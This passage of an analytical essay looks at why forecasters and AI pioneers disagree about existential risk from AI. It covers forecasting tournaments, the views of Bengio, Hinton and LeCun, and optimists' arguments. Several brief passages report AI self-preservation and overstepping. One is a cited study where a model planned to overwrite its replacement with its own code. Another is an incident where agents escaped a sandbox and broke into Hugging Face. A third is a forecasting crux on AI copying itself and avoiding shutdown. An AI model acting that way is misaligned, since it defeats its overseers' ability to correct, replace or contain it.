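Participants gave more mundane explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and feeling no connection with a team of mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the topic.

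Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent, and among the top fifth of experts (five people) it was 0.24 per cent. High scores may not be a good reason to trust these estimates, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. The experts had social ties too, and about 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

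The institute also found that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when it asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format, but the tournament did not test this. Small percentages from any such survey, including those of AI Impacts, may therefore depend partly on the format of the question.

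### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran another study with fewer people and more discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how, over eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

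The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 per cent at the start to 0.12 per cent at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The news partly explains that fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

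The institute counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes a future in which machines rule over billions of people, so the sceptics' figure covers a narrower range of outcomes than the AI Impacts question.

Poor engagement is a less plausible explanation this time, because members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. It is also fairly normal for opponents not to persuade each other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with people they disagreed with, about 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. The institute had also picked people who disagreed strongly, so they were unlikely to be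 easy to persuade.

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

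The sceptics' numbers show why it would narrow so little. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says that they gave the finding about a 1 per cent chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. By de Blanc's rule that expected changes of mind should cancel out, the absence of the finding should lower that estimate only to about 0.09 per cent:

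0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%.

The sceptics therefore expected to learn almost nothing by 2030. A positive finding would make them ten times as worried, but still far less worried than the other group. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a related real-world demonstration, though it does not by itself show that a system can copy itself or avoid shutdown.

Over longer periods the two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the worried group 88 per cent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing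 humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
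| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All eight figures are below 50 per cent, so on these tests both groups would have scored better by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky's claim that the absurdity heuristic does worse than chance is doubtful as a rule about history, but it describes this episode fairly well. Some teams had cited the poor record of AI predictions as a reason to expect slow progress, but this time the forecasters' mistake was to expect too little progress.

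The experts were about as accurate as the other group across all the resolved questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

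The institute also found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of any long-term risk, so neither the worried participants nor the sceptics can claim to be the better forecasters. The superforecasters' record, which the sceptics' supporters often cite, comes mostly from questions unlike those about long-term risk.

The sceptics' underestimate of AI progress weakens one reason for their low figures. People who were surprised by a mathematics medal in 2025 may also be wrong to expect humans to stay in control for another four centuries. The underestimate has less bearing on their other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, because a model that can win medals may still be unable to find people on remote islands. The institute's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Nick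 Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 per cent. In 2025 the institute also announced a panel of experts who would forecast AI progress repeatedly, which should make it easier to see when opinions change and after which events.

### Why informed people still disagree

Many AI researchers did not know the arguments in 2022. A commenter on Gates's first transcripts thought that many of the interviewees already knew the case for worry, often from reading part of *Superintelligence*. Gates replied that the five recommended interviewees had thought about it unusually hard, but that most of the people chosen through conferences had not heard of alignment or thought much about the world more than fifty years ahead.

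People new to the arguments can change their estimates of the risk quickly after hearing them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at the Harvard event where Nate Soares spoke. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Soares co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The newcomers' estimates before the event were no lower than the experts', so knowing less about the subject was not associated with less concern in this self-selected audience.

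Some low concern therefore comes from ignorance, which an hour of explanation reduces. But ignorance can't explain the disagreement in the institute's second project, where participants could state each other's case and their risk estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. Field hopes that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises. That is much more plausible for people hearing the arguments for the first time than for people who have discussed them for fifty hours.

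Different ways of thinking about AI might explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics in that project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that drove many large animals to extinction. These starting points lead to different expectations about what a very capable AI would do, even among people who agree that someone will build one. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent, although the later question covered extinction from any cause. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI, so most of the disagreement remained.

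But explaining researchers' reactions by their pictures of AI can easily become circular. A researcher who says that AI will be a tool without goals is denying a premise of the catastrophe argument, and calling this his worldview doesn't explain why he denies it. Field's correlations have the same limitation, because some of the beliefs in each cluster are little more than the argument's premises and conclusion.

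The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. Some of Gates's interviewees also wanted examples from current systems before they would consider working on alignment. One of Field's respondents complained that a text relied on naive extrapolation from a graph, which "anyone with a scientific brain" knows is impossible. That complaint was too sweeping, given how well the institute's trend formula performed. Still, it is reasonable to distrust long arguments, because one bad step can invalidate the conclusion.

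This doesn't fully explain the sceptics' forecasts either. They gave a 30 per cent chance of very bad outcomes from AI over a thousand years, although nobody has demonstrated such outcomes, and the demonstration they asked for would have brought their estimate for this century to only 1 per cent.

Arithmetic may be part of the answer. Suppose an argument has six steps, and one person gives each step an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it. That person's probability for the conclusion is 26 per cent. A second person who gives each step a one in three chance ends up at 0.14 per cent. These results are close to the two groups' initial medians, yet they don't require a very large disagreement about any single step. If the second person adopts the first person's 80 per cent for one step, the second person's estimate rises only to 0.33 per cent. No real participant's reasoning was this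 regular, but the example shows how a debate could settle an important question and barely change the participants' overall estimates.

One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would have changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thought this probably had less to do with conformity than with information, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that there is surprising new evidence. If so, a respected researcher who publicly changes position could influence colleagues who had already heard the arguments and not been persuaded.

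## Bengio, Hinton and LeCun after ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton announced that they had changed their minds about the dangers of AI. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun, and all three had helped develop deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they could all try the same chatbot, with much the same expert knowledge. Within months Bengio and Hinton were warning of catastrophe while LeCun called the idea ridiculous, so ignorance of AI can't explain their disagreement.

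### Bengio's account of changing his mind

In August 2023 Bengio described his change of mind in an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019 he had read an early copy of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about the danger of losing control of superhuman machines. He wrote that he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested "what it meant emotionally for me and my own career". He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he continued his own work on giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

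Bengio carried on with his work because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and because the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also doubted that anyone could design safety measures for an unknown machine. In his FAQ, a sceptic asks whether anyone could have worked out safety rules for aeroplanes before the Wright brothers, and Bengio answers that he "used to think exactly like this".

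When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some incoherent answers, which suggested that it was still a long way from deliberate reasoning. Over the next month or two, he grew more and more impressed by its command of language. Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, although its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. Scaling up an old design had apparently achieved this much, and Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that might close the rest of the gap. He therefore cut his forecast to between 5 and 20 years, "with 90% confidence".

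He also adopted Hinton's argument that a machine that worked on the same principles as a human brain would soon surpass one. Hinton reasoned that people pass on what they know by speech, at about 39 bits per second, while computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster.

The FAQ gives the same range as a 95 per cent interval, so the exact level of confidence shouldn't be taken too seriously. The range begins in 2028, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

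Bengio found the new estimate painful to accept because it made him question the value of his work and whether he was a good person. He wrote that people in this position tend to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He often thought of his grandson, then 20 months old, and some days he wished he could go back to not worrying. He told TIME that it was like learning, after a lifetime of trying to do good, that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

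On 31 May 2023 a BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He denies having said this to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he said the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking", especially for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful. Two weeks after the headline, Taylor (2023) repeated the word "lost" in Fortune, in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. Describing Bengio as lost makes his opinion easier to dismiss than describing him as having revised a forecast.

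Bengio asked people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty, mentioning confirmation bias and self-serving bias, and he didn't claim to be free of bias himself. He thought declaring doom certain and ridiculing it as science fiction were both mistakes, because a careful reasoner gives some weight to every view that is consistent with facts and logic.

In his essay, Bengio attributes motivated reasoning mainly to his earlier, calmer self, who was "somehow looking the other way". That may be accurate, but people who have changed their minds often describe their old views unflatteringly. His emphasis has also shifted. The essay gives the technical reasons first and mentions his grandson much later, while a 2025 TED talk, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (Bengio, 2025), begins with the boy playing with old toys as Bengio tries out ChatGPT. The two versions are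 compatible, but they don't show whether his forecast or his feelings changed first.

In his 2025 TED talk, Bengio cited new evidence from a study in which an AI system read that a newer version would replace it and planned to overwrite that version with its own code. This supports the premise about resisting correction, though a plan made in an experiment is much less than an actual escape. Bengio also complained that people treated his warnings as one more apocalyptic prediction.

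### Hinton and the sweetness of discovery

Hinton had been pessimistic for longer. After he gave a talk at the Royal Society in London in 2015, a reporter from The New Yorker heard him chatting with Nick Bostrom. Hinton did not expect AI to arrive before 2070 and thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

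When people asked Hinton how he could work on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and later said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Hinton had stopped doing this by 2023, according to *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023).

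When the reporter also asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. A baby can control its mother because of biology, but he thought less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He had therefore accepted an important part of the catastrophe argument eight years before he became famous for it, though he thought the danger was far away. In a 2021 speech, quoted in Daily Times' *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, he said that robots taking over was "a very long way off" and that autonomous weapons frightened him much more.

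Hinton shortened his forecast when he changed his mind about language models. He had considered them inferior to people at handling language. In 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much more text, he began to think that what went on inside them might be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain". He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further. In 2023 TIME reported that his estimate, like Bengio's, was 5 to 20 years.

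Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had behaved very responsibly. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* adds that he expected commercial rewards to overwhelm caution, and that his age, 75, was another reason for leaving. He told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

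Hinton has since become more outspoken. In November 2026 he said that he was not a doomer but that people might have been "better off never developing it", as Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports. He wants an independent authority to approve AI models before release, as regulators do with new drugs. In a documentary quoted in Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that he has a duty to use his reputation for this cause. In 2015 he cited a mother and baby as an exception to the rule that the less intelligent rarely stay in control. He now suggests building AI systems that care about people as a mother cares about her child, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), but nobody knows how to do this reliably.

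### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, while Hinton was still at Google, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The letter soon had more than 27,000 signatures, according to MIT Sloan. Bengio later said of the companies that "nobody paused".

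Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He told Metz that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. He also thought that stopping might be rational but that expecting it was naive, since companies and countries were competing. A few days after the pause letter, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI published their own letter about the risks. One of them was Eric Horvitz, whose panel had wanted to reassure the public in 2009.

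On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not.

These signatures made it much harder to argue that only outsiders were worried, which was the first objection on David Krueger's list. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be…*, argued that critics could no longer call the danger "a fringe idea that actual AI experts don't take seriously". That was right, but the post also called serious concern the dominant view among experts, and a list of prominent names can't establish that. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level outcome was the same in 2022 and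 2023. The signatures seem to have made the fear more respectable without changing what the typical researcher believed.

The extinction statement also gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 could both sign it honestly. And it required nothing of the companies whose heads signed it. Critics could now say that executives were exaggerating the power of their products. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes Sarah Myers West of the institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calling much of the talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". LeCun told Axios in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". They do, but Hinton's conversation with Bostrom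 shows that someone can expect a technology to turn out badly and still keep building it, so an executive who does the same is not necessarily insincere.

The idea had also reached people with no expertise in AI. Taylor reports on a June 2023 poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale meeting, including the heads of companies such as Walmart and Coca-Cola. Of those polled, 42 per cent said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years, and the other 58 per cent said that this could never happen.

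### LeCun's reasons

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded in Paris that same month, saying there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. But he called the threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" and described fear of an AI takeover as "a projection of human nature on machines". Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* discusses an interview in which LeCun said that intelligence had nothing to do with a desire to dominate and that builders could give AI systems a moral character.

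But instrumental convergence doesn't require a machine to enjoy domination. In September 2026 Hinton said that an AI system's main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it, and that it might "derive subgoals" that led it to want to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Belshaw found LeCun's suggestion about moral character laughable because people easily get around the safeguards on language models.

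LeCun also said that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". The switch is useful if somebody notices the problem in time and no copy is running elsewhere. For an unsafe system not to be built, people have to agree that it is unsafe, and competing companies then have to hold back. The failure of the pause letter is only weak evidence that companies wouldn't hold back, because they did not accept that their next systems were unsafe.

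LeCun compared AI to jet engines. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one, yet engineers later made them extremely reliable. Bengio had given up almost the same argument about the Wright brothers. He now thought AI was well past that stage, since more than 100 million people were using it. LeCun's comparison also assumes that engineers will be able to learn from AI's failures, as they did with jets. Boaz Barak and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree with each other about this.

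LeCun has a low opinion of current systems. According to Coinlive, he thought in 2023 that the debate was very premature until a machine could learn as well as a cat. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that, outside mathematics and programming, AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have accumulated and doesn't understand the physical world well enough. He added that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This is probably his strongest argument, because gradual progress would give people warnings and time to respond. It is less relevant to Joe Carlsmith's version of the catastrophe argument.

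LeCun has combined these reasons with a good deal of ridicule. In a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, he compared some scenarios to James Bond villains' plots and said that certain people were "in the business of being paranoid". Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in October 2026 he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded" and "crazy", and said that effective altruists in AI companies suffered from paranoia. He told Axios that talk of extinction was depressing a small proportion of high-school students. Richard Smalley had made much the same complaint to Eric Drexler about nanobots.

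LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the break-in at Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he said, blaming the people who designed a leaky sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain the agents). He may be right about the sandbox, but a system that breaks into another company while doing what its makers asked is a fairly good example of what worries Hinton.

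### What explains the split

The table compares the three men's views and positions in 2023, except for LeCun's assessment of language models, which comes from 2026. He was already dismissive of them in 2023.

| | Bengio | Hinton | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to human-level AI | 5–20 years | 5–20 years | Many years |
| Language models | Fluent, and improving at reasoning | Better than the brain in some ways | Poor at reasoning |
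| Keeping control | Nobody knows how yet | Doubtful | Experts will manage it |
| Employer at the start of the year | University of Montreal | Google | Meta |

Bengio and Hinton became alarmed when they did largely because their timelines shortened. Both say they had thought the danger was far off, and Hinton's remarks in 2015 and 2021 confirm his later account. But someone can expect a long wait for AI and still doubt that people could control it, as Hinton did in 2015, when he thought AI was at least 55 years away. LeCun's disagreement with them must be about something other than timelines, as it was among the Forecasting Research Institute's participants.

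Their opinions of language models differ in line with their forecasts. But LeCun's view that these models lack something important can't fully explain the difference in forecasts, because Bengio thought so too. Both men have worked on supplying what is missing. Bengio concluded from his work that human-level AI might be close, while LeCun, who is trying to build systems that reason better, told Axios in 2026 that it would not come "for quite a while".

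LeCun remained calm after he left Meta, which suggests that he wasn't calm just because Meta paid him. By 2026 he was executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs, and a professor at New York University, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), and he said that he was not worried "at all". He still has a financial interest, since AMI Labs is developing an alternative to today's language models and gains if people think those models are limited, but he was already saying they were limited when he worked at Meta. Hinton has said that his employer affected what he said in public, but his conversation with Bostrom shows that it hadn't made him optimistic.

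There is little evidence about temperament. Hinton was gloomy about AI even when he thought it was distant, which may reflect his character. Bengio was hopeful until 2023, so a lifelong trait can't explain why he changed his mind that winter.

Almost everything known about Bengio's distress comes from his own account. If he is right about its cause, he had a motive to reject the argument. LeCun has a similar life's work to protect, so the same motive could help explain his confidence, but nobody has shown that it does. Concern for family explains even less. Hinton told The Telegraph in 2026 that he was afraid of AI's future "because I have children," which is a good reason to care about a danger but not evidence that it exists.

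They may also have influenced each other. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", but his essay borrows Hinton's argument about how fast computers share knowledge. Their agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

Bengio's essay suggests an explanation for the disagreement that doesn't require bias. In machine learning, several models can fit the same data equally well but disagree strongly about cases the data don't cover. Nobody has experience of machines much more intelligent than people, so experts who agree about ChatGPT can reasonably differ about its distant successors. The difference also sounds larger than it is because the three men speak with different degrees of certainty. In 2023, according to Digital Trends, Hinton called the end of humanity "not inconceivable" and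 Bengio spoke of "too much uncertainty". Someone who gave catastrophe a 10 per cent chance could say either, but could not call it preposterous.

New events may not resolve their disagreement. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports that Hinton expects a large incident by the end of 2027, such as a temporary failure of power or financial systems. If it happens, LeCun could again blame poor engineering, and he might be right about that particular failure. Hinton could reply that people who can't contain today's systems are unlikely to do better with more intelligent ones.

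## The technological optimists' answer to the catastrophe argument

Yann LeCun stayed calm because he expected engineers to make AI safe. Other optimists wanted people to build AI quickly and thought hesitation was the greater danger, as Eliezer Yudkowsky had in 1999, when he hoped to hurry the Singularity. The best-known of them gave different reasons. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody could foresee what AI would do. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that fear of AI was a moral panic and that delay would cost lives. The effective accelerationists, a group of pseudonymous writers, appealed to thermodynamics.

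### Cowen and the unpredictable future

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that he thought most living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble, physically safe and without radical technological change, and so were psychologically unprepared for AI. He also thought nobody could predict the long-run effects of such change. The printing press, for example, helped bring about both the scientific revolution and the Wars of Religion, and its first users had no real idea of what was coming. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely" and extinction is a distant possibility, like every other future.

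Agnosticism alone is not a reason to go ahead, so Cowen added other premises. He argued that the long period of stability was ending anyway, and that people might as well gain something from the change. AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American power, whereas waiting might leave the alignment problem to China. He concluded that "we should take the plunge". He did not oppose precautions in principle, and had funded some alignment research through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

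Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing Cowen of arguing that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. He said that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people would not be reassured by not knowing what it would do.

Cowen had not explained why ignorance implies a low risk, so Alexander considered three reasons he might have had. The first was that inventions have never wiped out humanity. Alexander countered that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one a dozen or so times, and the earlier one is always gone. The second was that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so deserves a probability of 1 per cent. But anyone can lengthen the list by inventing more outcomes, and they need not be equally likely. The third was that an unproven danger counts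 as zero, which some doctors seemed to assume when they said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people.

Extinction is also a category of many possible scenarios, not a specific scenario in Cowen's sense. Suppose AI could end humanity in 40 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of half a per cent. Each is "pretty unlikely", but together they come to 20 per cent. These figures are invented and aren't evidence that the risk is high, but they show that the total risk isn't necessarily low just because each scenario is unlikely.

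Alexander went too far in the other direction when he wrote that a statement about which someone is totally uncertain should get 50 per cent. A person who knows nothing about whether humanity will flourish, muddle through or die out cannot give each outcome 50 per cent, because the probabilities would add up to 150 per cent. Neither man can get a probability from ignorance alone. Alexander's own estimate was 33 per cent, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot, but he did not give his reasoning in the post.

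Cowen's agnosticism was also selective. He expected the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably and ruled out international cooperation, but if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, he can't either. He allowed that people can make imperfect short-term predictions, but a warning about AI may be one of those. An engineer can predict that a reactor design will melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation.

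Alexander did not answer the point about stability, which holds despite his criticism because it doesn't depend on the risk being low. If upheaval is coming with or without AI, refusing to build AI will not keep people safe. But they may still be able to choose how fast to build it and to take precautions.

Cowen had a debunking explanation too. He called nearly all the reactions he saw "copes", from optimists and pessimists alike, and thought people who kept arguing about AI would grow more pessimistic because destruction is much easier to describe than a society that holds together. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project does not support this prediction, since the worried group ended it slightly less worried, though its members were arguing with opponents rather than talking themselves into pessimism. Cowen's own view also sounds like a cope, since he wrote that his framing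 of the question helped him "come to terms with current AI developments".

Cowen has kept to this position. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) said that people worried about AI risk needed a more convincing case and were too willing to empower the state. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) predicted both unprecedented flourishing and a crisis about what it is to be a person.

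### Andreessen on panic and delay

Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published a long essay on the firm's website on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement that Bengio and Hinton signed. Guzman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that Andreessen wanted people to stop "freaking out". He began the essay by claiming that human intelligence improves almost everything people care about, including health, income and science. He expected AI to add to that intelligence, so he considered developing it a moral obligation.

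Marc Andreessen attributed the fear of AI to moral panic, and said that every important technology from electric light to the internet had provoked one. He conceded that a panic can inflate a legitimate concern, so the pattern does not show that this concern is false. He also borrowed a distinction from economics between Baptists, who supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol harmful, and bootleggers, who supported it because they could profit from it. In his view, people sincerely worried about AI were the Baptists, while the bootleggers were executives who wanted regulation to keep out competitors and anyone paid to warn about AI. By the same test, Andreessen is a bootlegger on the opposing side, because his firm invests in AI companies.

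Andreessen agreed that naming people's motives was not enough, and he offered an argument about the danger itself. He called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He argued that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. But the catastrophe argument doesn't require AI to be alive, since a program can pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess program does when it takes its opponent's queen.

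He did accept that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would misuse AI, and that China might come to dominate it. He recommended existing laws and AI-based defences against misuse, and wanted the West to respond to China by developing AI as fast as possible. Both remedies involve more AI, so he stood to benefit from them as an investor in it, but they may still be right.

In October 2023, Marc Andreessen published the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023), and its next sentence calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (404 Media). A commentary in Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end.

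A fuller reply is that humanity can still enjoy a delayed benefit, whereas extinction is final. But people who die during the delay never receive the benefit, so Andreessen has a point, and those deaths should be weighed against the reduction in risk. About 60 million people die each year, and about eight billion are alive. If a year's delay leads to *L* deaths that AI would have prevented, it still saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, when it lowers the probability of extinction by more than *L* divided by eight billion.

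| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

The calculation counts only people now alive, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. By this calculation, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, who put the risk at 0.12 per cent, should reject a year's delay that causes more than about 10 million deaths, even if it removes the whole danger. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent should accept the delay in the bottom row if it removes a thirteenth of the danger.

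Andreessen puts the danger of an AI catastrophe at zero, so he counts any delay as a pure loss. Readers who reject his comparison of AI to a toaster therefore have no reason to accept his charge that delay is murder. Even if the danger is real, delay is justified only if it makes AI safer. If researchers learn nothing in the extra year, or only the careful companies stop, people whom AI could have saved will have died for no gain in safety.

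### Effective accelerationism

Two writers using the names Beff Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founding text of effective accelerationism (e/acc), on 10 July 2022. It set out what they called a physics-first view. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the AI hardware company Extropic (Fortune, 2023).

Their reasoning begins with dissipative adaptation, a theory associated with the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of it. Beff Jezos and bayeslord take this to mean that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They say that life does this well, and intelligent life better. They also regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it moves resources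 to the organisations that use them best. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

A reader of the *Notes* answered with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The story is unkind but fair, since a tendency in nature is not a reason to help it along. Thermodynamics is also a poor guide to how fast things happen. It allows paper to burn in air, but a library may stand for centuries, as its owners want.

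Beff Jezos and bayeslord also make a case for markets that does not depend on the physics. They argue that regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. They also cite Fisher's theorem, which relates the rate at which natural selection raises average fitness to the amount of variation in fitness. On this reasoning, a society that allows many experiments should adapt faster than one that allows few. This is a respectable argument for leaving most technologies alone, but it assumes that people survive the failed experiments and learn from them. A market can replace a bankrupt company, but if the catastrophe argument is right, one failed experiment could kill everyone.

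The founders' answer to that argument is unusual because they accept part of it. They say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and that intelligence must move to other materials to spread to the stars. They add that human intelligence would never have arisen if every species in the human family tree had feared its own offshoots. Alexander used almost the same history as a reason for alarm, because the earlier species died out. On this point the two sides disagree more about whether such an outcome would be a loss than about whether it could happen.

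The *Notes* offer one reassurance, that conscious minds will out-compete unconscious "zombie" ones, but give no evidence for it. If it is wrong, a universe full of machines might contain no conscious beings, an outcome the founders would presumably also regret.

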